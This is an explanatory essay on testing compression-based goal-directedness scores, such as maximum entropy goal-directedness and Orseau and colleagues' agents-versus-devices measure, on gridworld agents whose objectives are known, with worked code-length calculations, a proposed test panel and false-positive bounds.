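# Testing compression-based goal-directedness scores on agents whose objectives are known

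## What these scores measure and why they need testing

A goal-directedness score measures how much a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal. Compression-based scores compare the lengths of two descriptions of the same behaviour. The first records what the system did without mentioning a goal, while the second names a goal and uses it to help record what the system did. The score is positive if the second description is shorter, and it increases with the difference in length. Interest in these scores is partly philosophical. It is also practical because, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, many concerns about harm from AI are about systems that pursue goals.

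The obvious way to check whether the scores work is to test them on agents whose objectives are known.

### Policies, rewards and code lengths

Most of this work takes place in a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for an agent that acts step by step. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the usual definition, which includes a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. In a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares, the state is typically the square on which the agent stands, and the actions are steps up, down, left and right. A reward function assigns a number to states or to transitions between them, where a transition includes the action that caused it. A discount factor below one makes later rewards count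 for less. The reward function formally represents the agent's goal. For example, a reward of +1 on the square with the cheese and 0 everywhere else represents the goal of getting to the cheese.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, or after each history if the agent has a memory. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state or after the same history. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy collects more discounted reward on average. In reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward function and finds a good policy by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour.

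Code length is a measure from information theory. If a model gives probability q to the action the agent then takes, an ideal code based on that model uses −log2(q) bits to encode the action. That is 2 bits if q is 0.25, 1 bit if q is 0.5, 0.32 bits if q is 0.8, and 0 bits if q is 1. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. The code lengths of successive actions add up, so the better a model predicts the actions, the shorter the total code length.

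Models take bits to state as well, and a fair comparison has to count them. *Minimum description length*, a principle that *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) sets out briefly, does this with a two-part code: the bits for the model plus the bits for the data given the model. With a goal in the place of the model, the scores take this common form, where L stands for code length:

saving = L(actions without a goal) − [L(goal) + L(actions given the goal)]

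The term before the minus sign requires a model that describes behaviour without mentioning a goal. The model can choose actions uniformly at random or use a table from observations to actions. The term for the actions given the goal requires an assumption about how an agent with that goal behaves, usually that it acts optimally with some room for error. L(goal) is the length of the goal's description, which some scores leave out.

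The number of bits saved can also be expressed as odds. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) estimate the probability that a system is an agent, which they describe by the function it optimises, rather than a "device", which they describe directly as a mapping from inputs to outputs. They start from even odds and apply Bayes' rule, so a saving of 10 bits means odds of about a thousand to one in favour of the goal-based description. In the idealised version of their scheme, a description that takes n bits has a prior weight of 2 to the power −n, which has the same effect as counting n bits against it.

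This arithmetic is based on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An observer takes what he called the intentional stance by treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and is right to do so when it helps predict what the system will do. Orseau and colleagues discuss three of his examples. Newton's laws directly give the parabolic path of a falling stone, which a "want" to reach the ground does not explain. For a thermostat, the mechanical description "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as long as the goal description "keep the temperature near the setting". For a game-playing computer, the goal description is much shorter. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, maps a board position straight to a move, and a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. The network is entirely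 reactive but can still be described by its goal, because the criterion is the length of the description, regardless of whether the system plans internally.

### A mouse and a piece of cheese

MacDermott and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. A mouse sits in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

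Under uniform chance, each decision takes 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, to encode. The goal model assigns a reward of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A model of a perfectly rational mouse would give probability zero to a move that this mouse makes one time in five, so the code length would be infinite. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a softened optimal policy, which weights each action by the exponential of its expected reward times a rationality parameter. The parameter runs from zero (pure chance) to infinity (no mistakes). Setting it to the natural logarithm of 2 gives the two moves weights of 2 and 1/2, and hence probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which match this mouse's behavior exactly.

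Under the goal model, a move towards the cheese takes 0.32 bits to encode and a move away takes 2.32 bits. The average is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits, or 0.50 nats. Chance takes 1 bit per decision, so the goal model saves 0.28 bits, which is the 0.19 nats that MacDermott and colleagues report. If the mouse always moved towards the cheese, the saving would be the full 1 bit.

That figure does not subtract the bits needed to specify the goal, because their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), counts only how much better a softened optimal policy predicts the agent than uniform chance does. Calculating those bits requires counting the possible goals. Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it does not change MEG, so a mouse can have only three preferences about this cheese: for it, against it, or indifferent. Specifying one of three equally likely options takes log2(3),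 or about 1.58 bits.

| Decisions | Chance (bits) | Goal plus actions (bits) | Average saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.31 | −1.31 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.75 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.19 | −0.19 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 5.92 | +0.08 |
| 20 | 20.00 | 16.02 | +3.98 |

So the average saving exceeds the bits needed to state the goal only from the sixth decision onward. In a single run, each step towards the cheese gains 0.68 bits over chance and each step away loses 1.32, so the mouse must go the right way in at least five of the first six decisions for the saving to exceed the bits needed to state the goal. A mouse that goes the right way with probability 0.8 does this in about 66 percent of runs.

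A mouse that tosses a coin will make at least five of its six moves in the same sense, all but one towards the cheese or all but one away from it, in 22 percent of runs. A tester who then picked whichever preference fitted best would find a positive saving and attribute a goal to an animal that has none. With sixty decisions this happens in fewer than 1 percent of runs. (The calculation is still a little generous, since it charges nothing for stating the figure 0.8.)

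### Every policy is optimal for some reward

More data fixes the problem of short records, but not the problem with rewards. If the choice of reward function is unrestricted, any behaviour is optimal under some reward function.

Cao and colleagues, who trace the problem back to work by Stuart Russell in 1998, give two constructions. The first is a constant reward. If every action in every state earns the same reward, all policies are optimal, including the coin-tossing mouse's. This does little harm to a compression score, because a goal that makes every action optimal doesn't help predict which one the agent will take, and so saves no bits. The second construction does more damage. It starts from any deterministic policy and assigns a positive reward to the action that policy takes in each state and zero to every other action. The policy is then the only optimal one, and the "goal" predicts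 each move with certainty.

In a hypothetical example, the same record of one agent's behavior can give a saving of 100, 80 or 0 bits, depending on whether the score counts the bits needed to specify the goal and which goal-free model it uses for comparison. Suppose the agent has four actions and ten states, and its programmer randomly chose one fixed action for each state. Encoding fifty decisions takes 100 bits under a uniform random model. It takes none under a reward that copies the agent's actions, once that reward has been specified. A score that ignores the bits needed to specify the goal would therefore report a saving of 100 bits, the maximum possible. There are 4 to the power 10 such rewards, so specifying one takes 20 bits, and counting those bits reduces the saving to 80. But a plain table of the agent's ten actions also takes 20 bits and predicts every move, so the saving is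 zero if the table is the goal-free model.

Cao and colleagues prove that even a random policy is optimal for some reward, provided that it gives every action some positive probability and the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied (entropy regularisation). The simplest such reward is the logarithm of the policy's own action probabilities, multiplied by the size of the bonus. Many other rewards also work, because any assignment of numbers to states yields a reward that fits the policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, had already characterised the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

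McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, extend the point to agents with memory. In their framework, an observer can attribute to a system a goal and beliefs about its surroundings, which need not be accurate. They show that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is uniquely optimal for some such attribution. To prove that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some attribution, they use an imaginary world in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success impossible. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and single out the approach of Orseau and colleagues as one that has to overcome it. Their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way even in principle.

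That conclusion seems too strong as an objection to compression scores. The theorem shows that a goal is always available, but not how long a description that goal needs. McGregor and colleagues list as a limitation that their framework cannot rank one attribution above another, and they suspect that "it must do exactly what it does" will rarely if ever be a fruitful explanation of a real agent. A compression score is meant to supply the missing ranking. MacDermott and colleagues accept that any measure needs some protection against rewards that overfit, and they name two kinds. The one they choose is to keep the agent's own actions out of the things a reward may depend on. The other is to penalise complicated rewards, as Orseau and colleagues do in the idealised version of their scheme.

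The meaning of a score depends on which rewards it allows, the description length it assigns to each one, and the goal-free model used for comparison. No theorem establishes which settings are right. A researcher could tune them until the results looked sensible for familiar animals and machines, but that would rely on the same intuitions about what has a goal that the score should improve on.

### What agents of known making can settle

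A known-objective agent is one whose construction or training reward the tester knows. Some are built without a goal, such as a policy that acts at random or a reflex policy, which uses a short rule to map the current observation (and perhaps the last action) directly to an action. Others are built with one, such as a planner that computes the shortest route to a target. Intermediate cases include planners that act at random on a fixed fraction of steps and agents trained by reinforcement learning on a reward someone specified.

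With such agents, a tester can check whether a score ranks them sensibly, with a planner above a noisy copy of itself and the noisy copy above a random walk. The tester can also look for false attribution, which is a high score for an agent built without a goal. Candidates for this second test include the dice-built agent above and an agent that stands still or repeats one action forever.

Some of these agents provide firmer evidence than others. The tester knows that a random policy has no goal, so a high score over a long record counts against the scoring method. With a trained agent, the tester knows the reward but not whether the agent pursues it. A low score may then mean that the scoring method is bad or that the training failed, and the tester needs other evidence, such as the reward the agent actually collects, to tell which.

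These scores cannot establish that an agent "really" has a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness has no objective measure and that a score only reflects how well a formal model fits a system. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid without cheese. Every path is then equally good, so a random walk is indistinguishable from a search for cheese, and MEG is zero for every mouse. MacDermott and colleagues would treat this zero as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that the mouse has none. That seems right, and it means that a score of zero cannot rule out that an agent has goals.

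Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how one would distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from a mouse that wants this piece of cheese, or wants it now. In a compression score, goals that predict the same moves on the test board give the same code length for the actions, and only the length of the goal's description can differ. Which goal scores better then depends on the language the tester uses to describe goals. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in their own measure, which they describe as relative to an observer's background knowledge and biases. Rajcic and Søgaard do not reject such measures outright, but they ask researchers to state their models' assumptions openly and use the models only where they fit. Testing on agents whose objectives are known is one way to learn where they fit.

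## Choosing the test agents and predicting their scores

Testers should write down the scores they expect before running anything, because they can get almost any group of agents to rank in the right order if they adjust a score's settings after seeing the results.

The panel has eight agents in a gridworld with four moves, where encoding each move takes 2 bits if all four are treated as equally likely. Four agents have no built-in goal: one that picks every move uniformly at random, one that always repeats the same randomly assigned move in a given square, a reflex agent that turns right whenever it faces a wall, and one that makes the same move forever. The other four have an objective: a planner that computes the shortest route to a target, the same planner with noise, a planner that changes its target partway, and a reinforcement-learning agent saved at several checkpoints during training.

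### What each agent should score

The exact planner should have the highest score. If only one move is best at each step, a goal model that expects the best move saves the full 2 bits per decision. If two moves tie, it saves 1 bit. How often moves tie depends on the board. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compared a language-model agent with a planner that used A* search, a standard shortest-route algorithm, on grids of 7 to 15 squares a side. The grids ranged from fully open to mazes without circular paths. Such a maze has only one direct route, so the goal model would save 2 bits on every move. On an open grid, two moves tie on every square outside the target's row and column. The same planner could therefore score nearly twice as high in the maze, so the tester has to choose the board before predicting a score.

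That evaluation also stopped each run at 1.5 times the length of the shortest route, to filter out runs where the agent was stuck moving back and forth. A panel for testing goal-directedness scores should keep those runs, since an agent in a loop may well get a misleading score.

On a finite record, the planner's saving falls a little short of the maximum. The goal model of Orseau and colleagues gives equal weight to four possible targets and averages over all error rates from 0 to 1, because the observer doesn't know how reliable the agent is. If all T moves are best moves, the averaging adds log2(T + 1) bits to the code length, and the uncertainty about the target adds at most 2 more. For twenty moves in a maze, the total is at most 6.4 bits, compared with 40 bits under chance, so the goal model saves at least 33.6 bits.

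The noisy planner is epsilon-greedy. On a fraction epsilon of steps it picks at random from all the moves, including the best one, and otherwise it takes the best move. With four moves per step, one of them best, the long-run saving per decision is 1.50 bits at an epsilon of 0.1, 0.45 bits at 0.5 and 0.02 bits at 0.9. Orseau and colleagues define epsilon differently, so that noisy steps always avoid the best move. Under their definition, the same agent is uniformly random at an epsilon of 0.75 and becomes more predictable again above that. At an epsilon of 1 it never makes the best move, and the saving is 0.42 bits per decision.

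A high score can therefore come from an agent that works against its reward. MEG has the same property, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this can make the score negative when the agent collects less reward than it would by chance. Either way, the tester should record the reward next to the score.

For the trained agent, the predicted score at the start of training depends on how the program turns the network's output into a move. The untrained agent is close to uniformly random if the program draws moves from roughly even probabilities, but follows an arbitrary fixed table if the program always takes the top-ranked move. As training continues, the saving should rise with the reward the agent collects, unless the agent has learned to pursue something else.

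The goal-switching planner needs two predictions, one for a model with a fixed target and one for a model whose target can change. Suppose the planner makes 20 moves towards one target and then 20 towards another in the opposite direction, with one best move each time. Half the moves are mistakes for either target, so the fixed-target model saves only about 5 of the 80 bits. Orseau and colleagues also built a version of their goal model that allows the target to change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). This version encodes the same moves in less than 20 bits, saving more than 60.

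The table lists the predictions, with two disputed cases at the end. The middle columns compare the goal model first with choosing moves uniformly at random and then with a lookup table that maps observations to moves.

| Agent | Saving over chance | Saving over a table | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | s bits or more with probability at most 2^−s | Near zero, either sign | Firm against chance |
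| One random move fixed per square | High if rewards may copy the moves | Zero or below | Firm if the table can see the square |
| Reflex | Possibly high | Zero or below | Firm if the table can express the reflex briefly |
| Same move forever | Possibly high | Zero or below | Firm if starting squares vary |
| Exact planner | 2 bits per decision, 1 where two moves tie | Positive, growing with the variety of situations | Firm |
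| Noisy planner | 1.50, 0.45 and 0.02 bits as epsilon goes from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9 | Below the exact planner's | Firm as an order |
| Trained agent | Rises with the reward collected | Rises with the reward collected | Depends on the training |
| Goal-switching planner | Low for one fixed target, high if targets may change | Depends on whether targets may change | Firm as a contrast |
| Thermostat | High | Near zero | Disputed |
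| Go network without search | High, if the observer can work out strong moves | High | Disputed |

The agent that repeats one move needs varied starting squares because on some boards it begins in line with a target. It then makes the same moves as a planner would, so no behavioural score could distinguish the two.

### Two kinds of random agent

On a short record, the uniformly random agent looks the same as the agent with a fixed table of one random move per square. When the fixed-table agent reaches a new square, each of the four moves is equally likely. The two agents differ only when they return to a square, where the fixed-table agent repeats its earlier move and the uniformly random agent picks again at random. If T decisions fall on n different squares, a model of the fixed-table agent can save 2 bits on each of the T − n repeat decisions but, on average over all possible tables,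 nothing on the n first visits.

The uniformly random agent tests whether a score is high when behavior has no pattern, and the fixed table tests whether it is high when behavior has a pattern but no goal. The theorem of McGregor and colleagues separates the two agents in the same way. The fixed table is deterministic, so it is uniquely optimal for some goal and beliefs. The uniformly random agent is never uniquely optimal, because a random policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, every policy in it is optimal too. A tester who used only the uniformly random agent as a control could not detect a score that counts all regularity as goal-directedness.

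In a deterministic gridworld, a control agent that follows a fixed table must return to an earlier square within as many moves as there are squares. From then on it repeats the same loop, so a record of a thousand moves may contain only a handful of different decisions. The tester should therefore use many tables and start each from many squares.

### How often luck produces a saving

For the uniformly random agent, the prediction is a theorem. Let M(a) be the probability that the goal model gives to a record a of T moves, and let P(a) be the probability under chance, which is 4^−T. The saving is log2 of M(a)/P(a). The goal model is properly normalised if its probabilities for all possible records add up to 1 at most. When the moves really are uniformly random, the average of the ratio is

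Σ P(a) × M(a)/P(a) = Σ M(a) ≤ 1

A uniformly random agent yields a saving of s bits or more with probability at most 2^−s. For 10 bits, this is less than one run in a thousand. The bound follows from Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 2^s in at most a fraction 2^−s of cases.

The argument still holds when the agent receives observations, as long as the model predicts each move only from what came before it. The environment's probabilities then appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancel. If the model also predicts step by step, without knowing how long the record will be, the bound applies to the highest saving reached at any point, so it holds even if the tester chooses when to stop.

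A mixture of goals satisfies the condition if each goal's predictions are normalised and the weights add up to 1, as they do for the four equally weighted targets of Orseau and colleagues. The result belongs to the general theory of compression, for which Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of 10,000 coin tosses that almost certainly no program can compress. *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values* (2025) connects code lengths with ordinary significance tests: if the ratio averages at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested, a difference in code length comes with a guaranteed limit on the rate of false alarms, which here means goals attributed to agents that act at random.

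The tester can use this to check the scoring program. If the tester scores several thousand uniformly random agents and clearly more than 1 in 32 save 5 bits or more, the program has a fault or its goal model is not normalised.

### Picking the best reward for free

The bound fails if the tester picks the reward that best fits the record and the score doesn't count the bits needed to specify that choice. For example, the tester might choose between "wants the cheese" and "wants to avoid it" after seeing the coin-tossing mouse's first six moves. With probability 2/64, those moves all go towards the cheese or all go away from it, so one of the two preferences predicts every move and saves all 6 bits. The bound allows a 6-bit saving with probability at most 1/64.

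With K goals to choose from, the limit rises to K × 2^−s, and subtracting log2(K) bits from the score brings it back to 2^−s. If the rewards may copy the agent's moves, there is one for each possible record. One of them always fits perfectly, so every uniformly random agent gets the maximum score.

Fitting a continuous parameter, such as the mouse's rationality, also requires a penalty. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a method called normalised maximum likelihood. For each possible record, the method takes the probability given by the model that fits that record best, then divides it by the sum of these probabilities over all records. The results add up to 1, so the bound holds again, and the penalty is log2 of the divisor. Together, the mouse's preference and rationality parameter can match any probability of moving towards the cheese, and the penalty for fitting both is 1.9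 bits for six moves and 3.4 bits for sixty.

Whether this matters for MEG depends on whether the tester has the whole policy or only a sample of moves. If the tester knows that the policy is uniformly random, MEG is exactly zero for every reward, so picking the best reward causes no error. But MacDermott and colleagues also estimate MEG from recorded runs, and they call the estimate unbiased. It is unbiased if the rationality parameter is fixed in advance, but not if the tester fits the parameter to the same runs, because the fitted model can always match chance and so never does worse. Over six moves, the coin-tossing mouse gets a positive estimate 69 percent of the time, and the average saving is 0.8 bits when it should be zero.

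The version of MEG for unknown rewards is more prone to overfitting, because it also searches through all the rewards a neural network can represent and applies no penalty for the search. A tester can't add up the best fits over all possible records for such a network, but can score several hundred uniformly random agents on records of the same length and see how high they score.

### When the comparison is not with chance

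The derivation still works if a table model D replaces uniform chance. The average of M(a)/D(a) is at most 1 when the moves come from D, so the bound then covers agents drawn at random from the table model's population, but no longer the uniformly random agent.

Orseau and colleagues scored one uniformly random path. The 99 moves they tabulate take 137.2 nats to encode under uniform chance. Their goal-free model, a table that has to learn how often the agent makes each move in each context, took 141.6 nats. A goal model that merely matched chance would have beaten the table by 4.4 nats, giving odds of about 80 to 1 in favour of a goal even though the moves were random. Their goal model took 144.1 nats, so the table still scored better. Mixing uniform chance into the goal-free model with a weight of one half would remove the risk of such a false positive. Its code would then be at most 1 bit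 longer than chance's, and the probability of a goal model saving s bits on a random path would be at most 2^−(s−1).

The guarantee for one particular reflex is much weaker than for a reflex drawn at random. The table model combines six kinds of cell ahead with four possible last moves, giving 24 contexts and 4^24 deterministic tables. If all tables had equal weight, naming one would take 48 bits, and the bound for that reflex would rule out nothing until the saving passed 48 bits. The model also does not include the agent's position. An agent with a fixed, randomly chosen move for each square may therefore look irregular under this model until it falls into a loop, although a table of squares would describe it perfectly.

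A goal-free model can also be too powerful. In the idealised version of Orseau and colleagues' scheme, it ranges over all computer programs. Some of those programs contain a planner, so the goal description can never save more than the length of the planning program. The exact planner's saving over such a model should therefore level off as the record grows, whereas its saving over a table keeps growing as long as the agent meets new situations.

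### Thermostats and Go networks

A score that ranks a noisy planner above the exact one, or that regularly indicates goals in uniform noise, is faulty. There is no such clear right answer for the thermostat, which Orseau and colleagues place "on the knife edge" between the two kinds of description. Its saving over a table should be near zero, and the sign will depend on the language the tester uses for the descriptions. McGregor and colleagues cite the textbook by Russell and Norvig among works that count simple feedback systems as agents, and the philosophers Dretske and Jonas among those who don't. A score near zero would satisfy neither side, but I see no reason why it should. A score far from zero would suggest that one of the two descriptions had an unfair advantage.

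The dispute over AlphaGo's policy network is different because the compression account makes a definite prediction about it. The network should score high even without search, because its goal can be stated so briefly. Someone who thinks pursuing a goal requires looking ahead would predict a low score. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) also considers a system's internal workings, and reserves genuine agency for the highest of three classes of information processing. A behavioural test cannot settle which of these uses of "goal-directed" or "agency" is correct.

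The high prediction also assumes that the observer can work out what a strong player would do. This takes a lot of computation, which the one-line goal doesn't account for. Orseau and colleagues meet the same problem when they penalize the mechanical description for its computing time but not the goal description for its planning time, so everything may look like an agent. They suggest doubling the penalty for the goal's length to compensate, which is a rough fix.

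### Whether there is a truth for the scores to match

Rajcic and Søgaard would object to the whole panel, including its firm predictions. If goal-directedness has no objective measure, there is no true value for a score to match, and a "known objective" is only the description the agent's maker happened to use.

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument depends on how specifically a goal is described. They treat a goal as a set of propositions that describe a state of the world, to which one can always add another. A tennis player who wants to win may also want to win by a certain margin or within a certain time. Similarly, the planner's programmer wrote "reach the target", but "reach the target within thirty moves" and "reach row 3, column 7" may describe its behaviour on that board equally well. They add that several such descriptions can be valid together if each predicts well in its own context,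 and that people who probe for intentional behaviour will of course find it.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position from reinforcement learning in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, which includes where one draws the system's boundary and what one counts as a meaningful goal. For example, one can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, and some further principle has to explain why this is a poor description. Their argument is philosophical, and they give no formal proof. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* rejects this view, arguing that it makes agency a property of the perspective rather than the system.

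The panel does not depend on an answer to this dispute, because it tests predictions stated in advance rather than an inner essence. The predictions are about code lengths: which agent's moves a goal helps to predict, by how many bits, and compared with what. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as one possible principle for choosing a frame, and a compression score is a way to apply it.

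This reply is complete for the uniformly random agent. The 2^−s bound holds for any normalised goal model, however coarse or fine its goals, so a score that breaks the bound is wrong whichever frame is used. The prediction that the exact planner will score higher than its noisy copies is nearly as safe, since any goal that predicts the planner's best moves will predict a noisy copy's moves less well.

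The reply only partly addresses the coarseness of goals. If the tester moves the target, "reach the target" and "reach row 3, column 7" predict different moves, so the score can distinguish them. Similarly, a board with the target forty moves away can separate descriptions that differ in their time limit. If no board separates two descriptions, the tester would do better to report them as one goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG can also change when a tester records an outcome as yes or no instead of in fine detail, so the predictions have to specify that choice too.

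The reply is weak for systems outside the panel. A score that passes matches the makers' accounts of some simple agents, which is limited evidence about a system if nobody knows how it was made. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept this much, but they also point to a setting that the panel leaves out, since all its agents act alone. When two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed for the goal model's predictions grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

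## Comparing goals with reflexes on six gridworld paths

In 2018, Orseau and colleagues tested their score on six paths that a yellow triangle takes through a small maze. The triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way, and the maze contains a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. Two models encode the triangle's moves. In the goal model, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons. In the device model, it reacts to whatever is directly in front of it.

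The experimenter, rather than a planner or reflex program, chose the triangle's moves, so each path shows what a person thought circling, wall-following or heading for a balloon should look like. The six paths are therefore closer to worked examples than to samples of an agent's behaviour.

### How the goal model encodes a path

The goal model starts with one planner per balloon. Each planner gets a reward of 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 everywhere else. Because rewards are discounted, its best moves are those on a shortest route, and two moves may tie.

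Each planner is epsilon-greedy and makes a mistake with probability ε. If b of the four moves are best, each of those has probability (1 − ε)/b and each of the others has probability ε/(4 − b). For a path of T moves, of which T⁺ were best moves for balloon u, the equally weighted average over all values of ε has a closed form:

π(u) = [product of 1/b over the best moves] × [product of 1/(4 − b) over the other moves] × 1/[(T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)]

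Here C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ moves out of T. The last factor is the integral of (1 − ε)^T⁺ × ε^(T − T⁺) over ε.

The formula also gives a probability for each move in turn. If j of the first k moves were best moves, the model assigns probability (j + 1)/(k + 2) to the next move being a best move. This probability is 1/2 at the start and 10/11 after nine best moves in a row, because the model updates its estimate of the triangle's reliability after each move.

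The goal model as a whole is the average over the four balloons:

M(goal) = [π(red) + π(green) + π(blue) + π(magenta)] / 4

If only one balloon fits the path, this averaging adds ln 4, or 1.39 nats, which is the score's penalty for specifying the goal.

On one of the six paths, the triangle takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though the shortest route takes 36. On a grid, every step to a new square makes the remaining route either one step shorter or one step longer. If the triangle never bumped into a wall, then 51 of its steps took it closer to the balloon and 15 took it further away. Recording which steps were mistakes takes ln 67 + ln C(66, 15) = 37.4 nats. Recording which of three wrong moves the triangle made each time takes 15 × ln 3 = 16.5 nats, and recording the choice of balloon takes 1.4.

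These terms add up to 55.3 nats, whereas Orseau and colleagues report 72.04. Ties can account for the difference, since each step with two equally good moves adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. About two dozen such steps would be enough. Coding all 66 moves as uniformly random choices among four takes 66 × ln 4 = 91.5 nats, so the goal model can still give a considerably shorter description when nearly a quarter of the moves are mistakes.

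### How the device model encodes a path

The device model is the table with 24 contexts, each of which pairs the triangle's last move with the kind of cell ahead. In each context, the model treats the probabilities of the four moves as unknown and averages over all possible sets of probabilities with equal weight. If the triangle visits context c a total of n(c) times and makes move i there n(c, i) times, the result is:

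M(device) = product over contexts c of 3! × [product over moves i of n(c, i)!] / (n(c) + 3)!

The probability of a move in a given context is (n + 1)/(v + 4), where v is the number of earlier visits to that context and n is the number of times the triangle made that move on those visits. On the first visit, every move has probability 1/4. If the triangle then always makes the same move, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on. Six identical responses take 4.4 nats to encode, compared with 8.3 if the four moves are always equally likely. Contexts that the triangle never meets add nothing to the total.

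This rule makes it easy to check the path in which the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps. If each lap takes four moves, the triangle meets four contexts, one of them seven times and the others six times each. The formula then gives 4.79 + 3 × 4.43 = 18.08 nats. Orseau and colleagues print 18.01, which is probably a misprint, because the gap of 19.40 nats they print between the two models fits 18.08. The printed gaps for the other paths agree with their code lengths.

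Bayes' rule then turns the two results into a probability. With even prior odds, it is

P(agent) = M(goal) / [M(goal) + M(device)]

A lead of d nats gives odds of e^d to 1, so a lead of 7 nats is already about 1,100 to 1.

The goal model starts with the whole map, including the balloons' positions, and the shortest route from every square. It has to learn only which balloon is the triangle's goal and how often the triangle makes mistakes. The device model uses information from only one cell ahead and has to learn three free numbers for each context. This asymmetry is partly intended, because a goal is a short description only for an observer who knows the surroundings. But it also means that the device model represents only one narrow class of reflexes, so a worse score for that model doesn't rule out other descriptions without goals, such as a table of moves by position.

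### The code lengths

The table gives the code lengths in nats. The last column gives the saving in bits, and a positive number favours the goal model. The table also includes the code length under uniform chance for the three paths whose number of steps Orseau and colleagues state.

| Path | Chance (nats) | Device model (nats) | Goal model (nats) | Saving over device model (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
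| Circles, 25 steps | 34.7 | 18.01 | 37.48 | −28.1 |
| Turning at walls | | 26.09 | 43.33 | −24.9 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | | 18.16 | 11.31 | +9.9 |
| Detour to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 91.5 | 83.53 | 72.04 | +16.6 |
| Change of goal, switching allowed | | 64.49 | 30.30 | +49.3 |
| Change of goal, switching forbidden | | 64.49 | 92.14 | −39.9 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 138.6 | 141.64 | 144.11 | −3.6 |

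Each lap of the circling path ends where it began, so it contains as many steps towards any balloon as away from it, and knowing the target barely helps predict the next move. The goal model does worse than chance. The device model saves more than 16 nats compared with chance, because the triangle always responds in the same way to the same context.

Turning at walls is a harder case because the behaviour looks more purposeful. The device model still fits better by 17.24 nats, or odds of about 30 million to 1, because the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" accounts for the path. Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls".

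The four candidates did not include the tempting goal of avoiding collisions, so this result doesn't show that the reflex would have beaten it, though it probably would have. If the triangle only wants to avoid collisions, every move that doesn't hit a wall is equally good, so this goal can't predict that the triangle will keep going straight in the open and always turn the same way at a wall. Only a reward that copied the reflex could predict those moves, and its description would be no shorter than the reflex's.

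The straight path to the magenta balloon favours a goal by 6.85 nats, or about 940 to 1. It must have contained at least 11 moves, because a perfect path of 10 moves would take less than 11.31 nats even if two moves tied at every step. Chance would take at least 15.2 nats for 11 moves, so the goal model beats both chance and the device model. Its lead over the device model is small for such a clear case. Orseau and colleagues point out that a device description of this path is relatively simple, since a triangle that mostly keeps going in one direction will follow much of the same path. This overlap also leads the score to misjudge the corridor walker, which is a reflex policy.

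On the detour, the goal model scores 11.49 nats better than the device model, or about 98,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps. The device model predicts each move from the cell ahead, but the route to a distant balloon requires different moves in squares where the cell ahead has the same contents. It therefore predicts the path badly, although it still saves 8 nats of code length compared with chance.

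So the detour gets much higher odds than the straight path, even though the triangle on the straight path made no mistakes. The odds measure how much evidence a whole record contains, and a long record of a sloppy agent can contain more than a short record of a perfect one. Dividing by the number of steps would put the straight path ahead if it had 39 steps or fewer. The two paths also have different targets and cross different parts of the maze, so comparing them cannot test the prediction that a planner should score higher than a noisy copy of itself. That test would need both agents on the same board with the same target.

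### When the triangle changes its mind

In the fifth case, the triangle moves towards one balloon, then turns and heads for the green one. Neither target explains the path under the ordinary goal model. The path takes 92.14 nats under that model, 27.66 more than under the device model, which gives odds of about a trillion to 1 against a goal.

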